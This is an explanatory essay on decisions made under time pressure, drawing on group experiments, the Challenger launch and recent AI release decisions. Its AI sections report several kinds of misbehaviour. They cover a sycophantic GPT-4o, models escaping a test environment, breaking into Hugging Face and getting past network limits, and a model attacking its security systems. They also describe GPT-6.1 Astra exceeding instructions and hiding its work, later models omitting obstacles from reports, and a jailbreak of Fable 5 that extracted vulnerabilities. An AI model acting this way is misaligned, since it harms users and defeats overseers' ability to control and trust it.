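A short deadline does not always make a group's decision worse. Groups tend to choose whatever most members favoured at the start, so haste is most dangerous when that first preference is wrong and only one or two people know the facts that would correct it. Most experiments on this gave students minutes to decide, and none involved AI. The best-documented case comes from spaceflight.

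### Facts that only one person knows

Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked groups of four students to choose the best of three invented candidates for student president. Candidate A had the most good points. Some groups received all the information about every candidate. In the other groups, each student received only part of it, and the researchers chose the parts so that A looked bad. This is what one student read about the two leading candidates in one version of the experiment:

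| Candidate | Full profile | One student's copy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8 good points, 4 bad | 2 good points, 4 bad |
| B | 4 good points, 4 bad | 4 good points, 1 bad |

Each student had read about a different two of A's good points, so the group could have put together the full profile by talking. The researchers warned the students that others might know things they did not. But only 18% of the 38 groups with divided information chose A, compared with 83% of the 18 groups in which every student had read all the information.

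Discussion often reinforced the mistake. In the version shown in the table, support for B rose from 61% of students before the discussion to 75% afterwards. After the discussion, the students also remembered more of the winner's good points, which most of them had already read. Seven groups with divided information chose A, but all seven included at least two members who had preferred A from the start.

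Stasser and Titus did not vary the time available, so haste does not explain the difference. A longer meeting is also not enough by itself. In *Information pooling*, Winquist and Larson (1998) had groups of three decide which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups spent more of their discussion on facts that everyone had, but the quality of their decisions depended only on how much they discussed facts that just one member had.

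In the invented weekend case, everyone at Sunday's meeting may know that the launch is on Monday, 40 partners are waiting and the model passed most of its tests. Perhaps only one tester knows that the model left the unauthorised login out of its summary. If the group starts with what everyone knows and has to stop after 20 minutes, the tester may never mention it.

### Experiments with a time limit

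Kelly and McGrath (1985), in *Effects of Time Limits and Task Types*, gave groups of four either 10 or 20 minutes for a task. The groups with less time worked faster but generally produced poorer work. They also tended to keep up that pace on a later task, even when they had more time. A company that always rehearses in a rush may therefore teach its staff to hurry when they don't need to.

Results are more mixed when the group has to combine what its members know. Kelly and Karau (1999), in *Group Decision Making*, asked groups of three to decide which of two cholesterol drugs a company should sell. The members' first preferences strongly influenced the group's choice. But Bowman (2002), in *Effects of Time Pressure and Informational Access on Hidden Profile Solution*, points out that Kelly and Karau also found, unexpectedly, that groups in a hurry tended to find the better option even though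 no member could identify it from their own information.

The task may explain why. *Group interaction and group decision-making*, by Karau, describes a similar drug experiment in which members kept their fact sheets during the discussion, whereas Stasser and Titus collected theirs beforehand. A hurried group that has the facts in writing can compare them immediately, while people working from memory are more likely to repeat what they all remember. Though only a possible explanation, this is a good reason to bring the testers' original notes to a short meeting.

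Time pressure also does less harm when a skilled person can see the whole problem. Calderwood, Klein and Crandall (1988), in *Time Pressure, Skill, and Move Quality in Chess*, found that move quality in very fast games fell less for masters than for weaker players. A launch decision is different because the relevant facts are spread across several people.

These experiments mainly show what happens when people have less time to talk or think. A deadline of hours can also rule out a test that would take days, so the group has to decide without the result.

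### The Challenger teleconference

On the evening of January 27, 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. They were worried about the O-rings, the rubber rings that seal the joints between sections of each booster. Cold makes the rubber harder and slower to seal, and the forecast for launch time was about 26°F (−3°C).

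The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, usually called the Rogers Commission after its chairman, reconstructed the hours before the launch (all times are Eastern):

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:30 pm | Thiokol's engineers in Utah learn of the forecast and meet for an hour |
| 5:45 pm | In a first call with NASA, one NASA manager hears advice to delay, while his boss hears only questions to look into |
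| 8:45 pm | In a second call, the engineers advise against launching below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest earlier launch |
| 10:30 pm | Thiokol asks for five minutes to talk privately and takes about 30 |
| 11:00 pm | Thiokol's managers return and recommend launching |
| 11:38 am | Challenger takes off, and breaks apart 73 seconds later, killing all seven people aboard |

The engineers had about six hours to prepare for the second call. Their main evidence was that the worst leak of hot gas past the seals had happened on the coldest earlier flight. Someone on the call objected that gas had also leaked on a launch at 75°F (24°C). When the others asked Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, to quantify the danger, he said he could not. He had been trying to get data on how the rubber behaved since October, so a few more hours would not have been enough.

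George Hardy, a senior NASA engineer, said he was appalled by Thiokol's recommendation but would not launch against it. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, objected that Thiokol was proposing a new rule for all future launches the night before a launch, and that the rule might ground the shuttle until April. During the private discussion, two engineers kept arguing against launching. A senior Thiokol manager then told Robert Lund, the vice-president for engineering, to put on his "management hat", and four managers made the decision.

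### Who had to prove what

Lund later testified that Thiokol had always had to show NASA that its rockets were ready to fly. That evening, he and his colleagues tried and failed to prove that the motor would not work. He realised only days later that the roles had switched. Boisjoly also felt that the engineers had to prove the launch was unsafe.

They could not have met that standard even though they were right to worry. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, pointed out that five of the seals held on the day, so a proof that the seals would fail would have been wrong about those five.

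The standard of proof can affect a group's decision more than the evidence does. In the earlier example with invented numbers, the company should hold a model if the chance of a serious flaw is above 5%. If it holds a model only when someone can prove there is a flaw, it may launch one with a 40% chance of a serious flaw.

The Commission itself criticised NASA for this kind of reversal in a separate dispute about ice on the launch pad. Rockwell, which built the shuttle itself, had about an hour to finish its analysis before a 9 am meeting. It told NASA that it could not assure the launch was safe but never said "no-go", and NASA's managers did not take this as advice against launching. The Commission called Rockwell's position ambiguous but also thought NASA seemed to want proof that launching was dangerous. It found that the ice did not cause the accident.

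In a release meeting, "we can't rule out another login" could cause the same confusion. The chair should ask each person whether they recommend launching, and should not count "I don't know" as a yes.

### Vaughan's explanation

The Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers reversed their advice at NASA's urging to accommodate a major customer. The sociologist Diane Vaughan (1997), in *Targets for Firefighting Safety*, gives more weight to the years before that evening, when shuttles repeatedly returned with damaged O-rings. Each time, engineers and managers analysed the damage, judged the risk acceptable and flew again, and each decision made the next one easier. By the time of the call, a damaged seal no longer looked like a reason to stop. Vaughan calls this process the normalisation of deviance.

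The record supports much of this account. The engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had recommended earlier launches despite O-ring damage. The Commission also found that Boisjoly had warned in July 1985 that lives could be lost, yet in December Thiokol asked NASA to close the O-ring problem in its tracking system, although the company had not fully solved it.

Vaughan doubts that the managers knowingly gambled to keep to the schedule. They could have waited until that afternoon, when the forecast was 40 to 50°F (4 to 10°C), and she believes they would have if they had thought the morning launch was unsafe. She argues that they followed NASA's usual rules, which required engineers to support a recommendation with numbers. That requirement made sense for a recommendation to launch, but in hindsight, she writes, the engineers' concerns should have been enough to stop a launch.

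The deadline is still part of her explanation. The engineers set it themselves, because they wanted a decision before the ground crew began fuelling the shuttle at about 12:30 am. They divided up the charts and did not check them together. As a result, they presented evidence for a limit of 53°F alongside data suggesting that the seals would work at 30°F (−1°C). Some charts came from earlier presentations that had supported launching. Another hour of checking could have made the argument clearer, even without new data.

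The call also resembled the experiments on divided information. It connected 34 people at three sites who could not see one another. While Thiokol talked privately, people at the other sites expected a cancellation, and NASA's most senior decision-maker on the call was listing whom to contact to stop the launch. Thiokol's engineers in Utah did not know they had this support. When Thiokol came back and recommended launching, nobody at the other sites knew that its engineers still objected, and nobody spoke up when NASA asked for comments.

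The two accounts also disagree about the engineers. Boisjoly testified that no engineer in the room in Utah spoke in favour of launching. Vaughan (2004), in *Theorizing disaster*, replies that 15 working engineers took part in the call and that the Commission took testimony only from the seven who opposed the launch. Both may be right, since an engineer could have supported the launch without saying so. Vaughan spent years on records from before the accident, while the Commission had only three months to investigate it. But she also relied on interviews with managers who had good reason to prefer her explanation, and Boisjoly objected that she made the participants "sound like puppets".

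If Vaughan is right, more time will not help a group much once its members have learned to accept a warning sign. Before a release meeting, someone should list the earlier times the company saw similar behaviour and went ahead. In the weekend case, the team might find that it had excused smaller password incidents in three earlier snapshots.

### Imagining that the decision has failed

In a premortem, people imagine that a plan has already failed and write down why. It can take ten minutes. On Sunday, the chair could say, "It is Wednesday, and our model has brought down the hospital supplier's system. What happened?" People can then discuss the failure without first having to prove that it will happen.

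*Back to the Future* (Mitchell, Russo and Pennington, 1989) found that people gave longer explanations, with more specific events, when they treated an outcome as certain than when they treated it as possible. Placing the outcome in the past or the future made no difference by itself. The researchers did not test whether the explanations led to better decisions.

Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of the PreMortem Technique on Plan Confidence*, asked 178 people to assess a plan for a flu epidemic. A premortem reduced their confidence in the plan more than an ordinary critique or a list of pros and cons. This helps if people are overconfident, but a premortem might also make them doubt a good plan.

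It probably would not have been enough for Challenger. The engineers had already explained how the seals could fail, but the group still had no rule for what to do when nobody could say how likely failure was.

### An assigned opponent

A group can also ask someone to argue against the plan. *Effects of Devil's Advocacy and Dialectical Inquiry on Decision Making* (Schwenk, 1990) combined the results of laboratory experiments. People generally did better with an expert's recommendation and a critique than with the recommendation alone. This evidence is better than the evidence for premortems because it concerns the quality of decisions. But in some of the experiments people only read a critique, which is much easier than telling a chief executive to cancel a launch.

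Arguing for assigned positions can also bring out more information. In *Information sampling and group decision making*, Greitemeyer, Brodbeck and colleagues compared groups that used an advocacy procedure with groups that talked freely. The advocacy groups discussed more of both the facts that everyone had and the facts that only one member had. A fuller discussion gives the group a better chance of choosing well but doesn't guarantee it.

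The opponent should attack the case for launching. On the Challenger call, NASA's managers forcefully criticised the warning instead. Vaughan suggests that people might have reached a different decision if they had worked together to make sense of the little data they had. In the weekend case, the opponent could ask for evidence that the access controls would stop another login. If the opponent instead demands proof that there will be another login, the company may repeat NASA's mistake.

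### Written judgements before discussion

Having people write down their views before they talk takes five or ten minutes and, like the private cards in a matrix game, stops them copying one another. *Group Confidence Pressures in Iterative Decisions* reports an experiment in which 324 students estimated the answers to four problems. The average of separate estimates was somewhat more accurate than the estimates of groups whose members exchanged feedback, either face to face or in writing. Researchers could check the answers, so the result applies better to "how long would it take to cut off a partner?" than to "should we launch?"

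Writing can also help people remember to share what only they know. According to PsyBlog's *Why Groups Fail to Share Information Effectively*, people are more likely to mention such facts if someone asks them before the meeting to recall relevant information. In *Is a Meeting Worth the Time*, Medvec, Berger and colleagues recommend collecting information privately during the meeting, which suits a group with no time to prepare.

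People should not begin by reading out their recommendations. The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes experiments in which participants received all of a group's information about several candidates. Those who first heard which candidates the others preferred were worse at picking the best one, apparently because they paid less attention to the information.

In a release meeting, each person could therefore write the facts they know on one card and their recommendation on another. The chair would read out the facts first, starting with those that only one person listed, and collect the recommendations without reading them. This lets people change their minds before anyone else knows what they first recommended.

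### A default agreed in advance

A default settles what happens if the group runs out of time. The company could agree on Friday that if anyone responsible for testing still objects at 6 pm on Sunday, the hospital supplier will not get access on Monday. The objector would not have to prove anything by then.

The Challenger launch provides some evidence that such a rule can change a decision. NASA had no launch rule for the temperature of the booster joints. The launch director, Gene Thomas, testified that he would not have launched if the rules had included a 53°F limit. He said this with hindsight, but what happened that night also suggests that written limits matter. At about 11:30 pm, Mulloy took part in a call to a more senior manager about rough seas in the booster recovery area, because the weather there was outside an advisory limit. He did not mention the O-ring dispute, which he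 considered settled and which involved no breach of a launch rule.

Rules can also narrow people's attention. On the morning of the launch, an inspection team measured about 8°F (−13°C) on part of the right booster but did not report it because no rule covered surface temperature. A default for unresolved objections would partly avoid this problem, because nobody has to predict what the objection will be about.

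The company must also decide who can set the default aside. In July 1985, NASA formally listed the O-ring damage as a reason not to launch, but Mulloy waived this constraint before every later flight. Vaughan notes that a waiver was an official procedure that followed an extra review, but the Commission found that the senior managers responsible for the launch did not know about the constraint or the waivers. In the weekend case, only the chief executive should be able to set the default aside, and only after speaking to the person who objects.

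### One hour on Sunday

If the group has only an hour, it could use the methods in this order:

| Minutes | What the group does |
|---|---|
| 0–5 | The chair repeats the default and says who can set it aside |
| 5–15 | Everyone writes down facts and a private recommendation |
| 15–30 | The chair reads out the facts, and people check them against the test records |
| 30–40 | Everyone imagines a failure on Wednesday and explains it |
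| 40–50 | One person argues against launching, and the launch manager replies |
| 50–60 | Everyone writes a final recommendation and any remaining objection |

The experiments tested these methods separately, so they don't show how well the combination works. If the meeting starts late, the group should shorten the premortem before it cuts the time for reading out facts. The tester who knows that the model left the login out of its summary needs a chance to say so, and that takes less than a minute.

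## What happened when AI releases were decided in a hurry?

Nobody has investigated an AI release as thoroughly as the Rogers Commission investigated Challenger. The evidence comes from company statements, anonymous employees and news reports, and the people involved often disagree. Still, five decisions between 2024 and 2026 left enough of a record to compare:

| Decision | Time available | Evidence from testing | Who decided | What followed |
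|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch GPT-4o, May 2024 | Reportedly one week for tests of catastrophic risk | Results of a new procedure, run in a rush | OpenAI's leaders | Launch in May, then criticism from staff |
| Update GPT-4o, April 2025 | No known deadline | Good scores and user ratings, but unease among some expert testers | OpenAI | Withdrawal began three days after the rollout finished |
| Suspend Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Immediate effect | Thousands of hours of attacks, then a report of one jailbreak | US Commerce Department | Fable 5 returned on July 1 with stricter filters |
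| Pause training, summer 2026 | As long as OpenAI chose to take | A security incident, and signs that a new model was dangerously good at hacking | OpenAI | Two-week pause, and a release several weeks late |
| Hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Launch planned for October | The model exceeded its instructions and misreported its work | OpenAI | A successor came out in November |

### One week for GPT-4o, and days for o3

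In 2023, OpenAI promised the White House that it would test new models rigorously. The following spring, its leaders set a May launch date for GPT-4o, which would power ChatGPT. Three people told the Washington Post, in a report carried by the Sun Journal, that some members of the safety team felt pressured to rush a new set of tests for catastrophic harm. Before the testing began, OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party. "We basically failed at the process," one source said, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*.

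A member of OpenAI's preparedness team was less harsh, saying that the company had squeezed the timing to meet the launch date and was rethinking its approach, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week*. Windows Central's *OpenAI reportedly sent RSVPs for GPT-4o's launch party even before testing began* reports that an OpenAI spokesperson admitted the launch had been stressful for the safety team but denied that the company had cut corners.

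Both sides may be right. A team can finish every test on its list in a week and still have no time to repeat a strange result or repair a faulty test, especially if the procedure is new. The party invitations made a delay more awkward, though they don't show that the tests were poor. People who are already celebrating may start to demand proof that a model is unsafe, as NASA's managers did with the O-rings.

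Some of the testing also took place outside that week. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*, outside red-teamers worked from early March to late June, starting about two months before the launch and continuing after it, although some of the later work may have concerned features that OpenAI had not yet released.

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that testers had only days to evaluate OpenAI's o3, compared with six months of tests for GPT-4. The newspaper's sources said OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) reports that the newspaper had spoken to eight people familiar with the work.

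The drop in testing time from six months to days is hard to interpret. Automated tests can now do overnight what once took people weeks, so some of the lost time may not matter. But the UK AI Security Institute's experts needed far longer to break a newer, better-defended model than an older one, so some tests now need more time. The sources' complaint that testing had become less thorough is more worrying than the number of days. None of the 2024 or 2025 reports links the shorter tests to a particular harm.

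### The update that users liked

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic, or too eager to please. It flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

A longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes what the company knew before the launch. Experienced staff had spent time talking to the model, a step OpenAI informally calls a "vibe check". Some reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Nobody named sycophancy, and some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of its pre-launch tests measured it.

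The evidence for launching looked much stronger. The model did well on most of OpenAI's standard tests, including those of behaviour. OpenAI had also run an A/B test to compare users' reactions to the new and old versions, and the small group who tried the new one seemed to like it. OpenAI had to choose between these results and the subjective impressions of some testers. It launched because of the users' reactions, and later called this "the wrong call".

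The A/B test was a poor check on this fault. OpenAI had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believes this helped make the model more agreeable. A model trained to win approval will probably score well on a test that measures approval. The expert testers were the only people in the process whose judgement didn't depend on whether users were pleased.

The warning from OpenAI's testers failed much as Boisjoly's did before the Challenger launch, because nobody could quantify it. But OpenAI mentions no deadline, so more time might not have helped unless someone had used it to find out what was bothering the testers. An afternoon could have been enough. Each tester could have brought the conversation that felt most wrong, and the group could have looked for what they had in common. They could then have written 50 test messages as users with bad plans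 or unfair grievances and compared the old and new models' replies. This would probably have revealed the fault, since it became obvious within two days of public use.

There was some reason to trust the testers. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in under a year, so its staff had had practice and fairly quick feedback. Kahneman and Klein's other condition for skilled intuition is that there are reliable signs to learn. This is harder to check, because OpenAI does not report how often testers had felt uneasy about an update that turned out well. If they complained about every new version, the company had less reason to listen this time. Recording testers' complaints and how each update turned out would show how much weight the complaints deserve.

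By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the effect, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. This took about 24 hours because a faster switch could have caused new faults. By the time the previous version was back, people had been taking advice from the new one for several days.

OpenAI then promised to let problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality block a launch, even when the only evidence is a tester's impression and the A/B results look good. It also planned to try some models with volunteers before launch. The first commitment matters more for a hurried decision because a worried tester no longer has to produce a number by the deadline.

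### Three days from launch to suspension

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Like the later 5.2 versions, they were one model, released to the public as Fable with strong safeguards and to a small number of trusted partners as Mythos with fewer.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes thousands of hours of red-teaming before launch by the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff. None of them found a universal jailbreak. But in a few hours the UK institute developed a partial one that worked on single questions about software flaws, according to The Next Web's *US government orders Anthropic to kill Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic had said at launch that people would find narrow jailbreaks and would probably find a universal one eventually.

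At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a government directive under export control law. It had to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model inside or outside the United States. The order took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.

In *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison describes running a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. The model stopped replying at 9:59 pm, four hours and 38 minutes after the directive arrived. His script tested only one account and one route to the model, so other users may have lost access earlier or later.

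A tabletop exercise could have exposed the nationality problem before launch by having the staff on duty explain how they would cut off users from one country if a regulator demanded it. The invented three-hour game revealed a similar gap. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide to the order from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, now advises developers to consider whether they need controls based on nationality.

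### The government's reasons

Anthropic reports that the letter gave no details of the security concern, so outsiders must rely on other accounts for the government's reasons. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter, and describes the purpose as keeping the technology from foreign nationals.

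Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) attributes the order to work by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used it to get the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's first statement, on the evening of the order, described the technique as essentially asking the model to read code and fix its flaws, and did not mention the exploit code.

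There is a serious argument for acting quickly on such a report. Only the safeguards protected the public from a model that, by Anthropic's account, was better at finding and exploiting flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. On Friday evening, officials could not rule out that a technique that worked on a few flaws would work on many more. If it did, attackers could break into systems over the weekend, and nobody could undo that damage, whereas Anthropic could restore a suspended service. The report also came from a large technology company with its own security researchers, while the company disputing it had a new product to protect.

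The two sides had little reason to trust each other. *Fable's Return and Fallout* recounts that in February the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to provide a version of its model without limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Anthropic had sued over the label.

### Anthropic's objections

Anthropic complied but argued that the finding was minor because the flaws were simple and already known, and other companies' models could find them without any jailbreak. Later tests supported this by showing that at least eight other models, including Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration of an attack.

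Anthropic also objected to the standard that one narrow weakness in a model's safeguards justifies a recall. It argued that every safeguard in the industry has such weaknesses, so this standard would stop nearly all new releases. The government had given it only verbal evidence. Anthropic supports giving the government power to block unsafe models, but wants that power to be used through a fair and open legal process based on technical facts.

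The comparison with weaker models strongly suggests that the answers Amazon obtained were not dangerous in themselves, but it does not show whether the same technique could produce more dangerous ones. Anthropic concluded that the technique gave no access to Mythos-level abilities. It also says that researchers at the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. That is reassuring, although it is Anthropic's account of the government's view.

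### What a few hours could have settled

Suppose that on Friday evening, the Commerce Department had brought together its own testers, Amazon's researchers and Anthropic's security staff for a review of four or five hours. They could have answered some of the questions behind the dispute:

| Question | What the group could do that evening | What Anthropic later reported |
|---|---|---|
| Does the technique work on the released model? | Repeat Amazon's requests | It did, and a new filter blocks it in over 99% of cases |
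| Can weaker models do the same? | Give them the same code and compare the answers | They could |
| Does it unlock more dangerous abilities? | Try it on several harder targets, which would settle the question only if it worked | It found no such abilities |
| Has anyone used it to cause harm? | Search the three days of records since launch | It knew of no harmful result |
| Is a narrow jailbreak enough to withdraw a model? | Debate it, but without an agreed standard | It proposed criteria for judging severity |

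The first hour would have been best spent on the comparison with weaker models. Anthropic had already made a version of it by that evening, but had no procedure for presenting the result to officials before the order took effect, with Amazon's researchers there to challenge it.

The question about more dangerous abilities is harder to answer, because a few hours of testing could have confirmed a serious danger but not ruled one out. If the technique had opened a well-protected system at nine o'clock, everyone would have known that the order was justified, but even after failing on five hard targets, it might still have worked on a sixth.

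Searching for past misuse was unusually practical because Anthropic kept customers' data on these models for 30 days. The product was only three days old, so the company should have had a nearly complete record of how it had been used. But someone would still have had to write a search that could distinguish an attacker from a programmer fixing bugs.

No test could have settled whether a narrow jailbreak justified a withdrawal. The US government had helped attack the safeguards before launch, and both sides could have agreed then on what kind of failure would justify one. Testers had spent most of their thousands of hours looking for a universal jailbreak, but Amazon found a narrow one. The officials in RAND's European exercises had a similar problem when they tried to respond to a crisis without having agreed on what counted as one.

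Anthropic has since proposed scoring each jailbreak on four points: how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could discover it. Amazon's technique would score low on added ability but might score higher on ease of use, because the request was so simple. The criteria would have given the Friday group a common language, but Anthropic wants to keep its models on sale, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which are helping to develop the criteria, sell AI too. Officials would need to decide for themselves which scores require action.

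The group could also have considered options between doing nothing and a complete shutdown. For example, Anthropic might have sent all security-related requests to an older model over the weekend, or the government might have suspended both models for 48 hours and required a second decision on Sunday. A short suspension is much easier to defend than a long one, because most of the useful facts become known in the first day or two.

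The suspension lasted more than two weeks. The government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned the next day with a filter against Amazon's technique. The filter also blocked harmless coding requests more often, and some users complained that the model had become worse, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, and it set up a team to watch for jailbreak reports around the clock.

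The effects spread to other companies. TechRadar's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 is back after US shutdown it called 'a misunderstanding'* reports that OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and first gave access to a small group of vetted partners.

### When OpenAI's schedule gave way

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI immediately stopped its strongest models from running in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then checked each kind of work before allowing it to resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model earns rewards for good results. OpenAI used the time to attack its own research systems and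 extend its monitoring.

On August 7, OpenAI decided that Astra, an unreleased model that had played no part in the break-in, might have reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that the company's *Preparedness Framework* had committed it to pausing development in that case. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official as saying that the company had told the administration about the delay voluntarily. This is the clearest public example of a rule written in advance affecting a release. OpenAI did continue smaller-scale training under stricter controls, and it restarted its largest run on August 28.

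The delay gave OpenAI time to build a new test from some of the hardest tasks in the evaluation that had led to the Hugging Face break-in. The test checked whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of tests, while the delayed model, GPT-6 Astra, never did. OpenAI could not have run this test on the original schedule because it did not yet know it needed one. It released Astra in September.

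On September 20, another model in training got around OpenAI's network restrictions through a configuration fault and reached part of the internet. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's report on the company's November account. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that the account also mentions the decision to delay GPT-6.1 Astra.

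OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Internal tests showed that the model went beyond what users had asked for, sometimes without permission, and obscured what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*. News that OpenAI had shelved the release came a day before its annual developer conference and on the same day that Anthropic launched a rival model, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*.

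The evidence against GPT-6.1 Astra was easier to act on than the unease about GPT-4o in 2025, because testers could name the faults and compare the model with its predecessor. Holding it back was also relatively easy, since customers already had GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had other reasons to be careful. A Senate hearing on rogue AI agents was due that week, and Florida's attorney general was asking a court to block OpenAI's new models. Outsiders can't tell how much of the decision came from OpenAI's own standards and how much from this scrutiny.

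Seven weeks later, on November 17, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead. According to its system card, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model behaved about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. This resembles one of the faults that had stopped the release of GPT-6.1. Without comparable scores for GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2, it is unclear whether OpenAI mostly fixed the problem or accepted a milder form of it.

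OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models, and says that its September pause hurt its competitive position, according to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that employees at OpenAI and Anthropic still fear that executives will put profit ahead of safety. OpenAI responded that its new safety requirements could slow releases, and Anthropic said that it might hold back models even if doing so hurt the company.

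### Why these cases cannot show how often haste does harm

People know about these release decisions because something went wrong, somebody complained or a company chose to announce a delay. Hurried releases that caused no trouble rarely make the news, and neither do most releases where a company took its time but still missed a fault.

Selective news coverage can make haste look much worse than it is. If 100 hurried releases and 100 unhurried ones each led to ten failures, haste would have made no difference. But reporters may cover all ten of the hurried failures and only three of the others, because a missed warning before a deadline makes a good story. Readers would then hear about 13 failures, ten of them after a rushed decision.

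People can also mistake a hurried release for a success if testers had too little time to find a fault and users never recognise the harm it does. The absence of a known disaster after GPT-4o's launch in 2024 is therefore weak evidence that one week of testing was enough.

Nobody knows how the same model would have fared on a different schedule. Another week might have made no difference to the 2025 update, because OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and nobody had created one in response to the testers' unease. In the Fable 5 case, the company had tested for a long time and the government made the hurried decision, so a count of rushed launches would leave it out.

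AI companies could collect better evidence by recording, for every release, how much testing time they planned and used, which results were missing at launch, and what faults appeared in the next three months. Simply comparing hurried releases with slower ones could still mislead, because companies probably spend longest on the models that worry them most. Those models might have more problems after release than a small update approved in an afternoon. A fair comparison would need groups of releases with similar abilities, safeguards and numbers of users, and the largest AI companies may take years to produce enough of them.

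## Can AI systems make short exercises more informative?

Companies may need years to collect evidence from enough real releases, but AI models can play through an imaginary one in under a minute. In a short exercise, a model can play a role in a game, run the game by writing the scenario and deciding what follows from each move, or attack another model in a red-team session. All three uses save time, but the exercise is only useful if the AI behaves enough like the people it replaces, or finds faults that would matter after release.

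### A tabletop exercise in under a minute

*Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (Hogan and Brennen, 2024) describes Snow Globe, free software that uses AI models to play open-ended games. Each AI player receives a record of the game so far, a short description of its character and a question about what it would do. Another model acts as facilitator and combines the players' plans into a story of what happens next. The facilitator is told to include unexpected consequences, because real crises include events that nobody planned. It can also write injects, and people can take over any of these jobs.

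Hogan and Brennen used Snow Globe to simulate HAIWIRE, a tabletop exercise about incidents involving AI. Players draw an incident at random, then a series of injects, and respond to each. A single AI player, standing in for the whole group, finished in less than a minute, while a small group of people may need 20 minutes or more.

A company could run its launch plan through such a simulation 50 times in one night and look for steps that the AI players took but the plan leaves out. The simulation saves time because employees don't take part, but this also means it can't show whether the employee on duty knows how to cut off a partner's access, or give that employee practice doing it.

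In another test, the leaders of two invented countries argued over a province. Hogan and Brennen gave each leader a character that either put peace first or accepted war, and ran each combination 20 times. Armed conflict broke out in 1 game with two peaceful leaders, 4 games with one warlike leader and 14 games with two warlike leaders. The rise from 4 to 14 is too large to be luck, so the characters affected the story, but Hogan and Brennen warn against relying heavily on the raw probabilities.

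AI can also advise human players. In April 2025, six people played a game at IQT, the organisation behind Snow Globe, with AI assistants that had temperaments such as "pacifist" or "tactician". *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025) reports that three-quarters of the participants said their assistant had suggested a course of action they had not considered. Three-quarters of six is not a whole number, so some players probably didn't answer the survey. Everyone who answered thought the assistant seemed accurate, but this doesn't show that it was. Long replies sometimes overwhelmed players, which would be a bigger problem in an hour-long exercise.

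### Human and AI players in the same crisis

In December 2023, George Mason University gave the same crisis near Taiwan to two versions of a US national security committee. People played the members of one committee, and OpenAI's GPT-4 played every member of the other. University staff played China against each committee separately.

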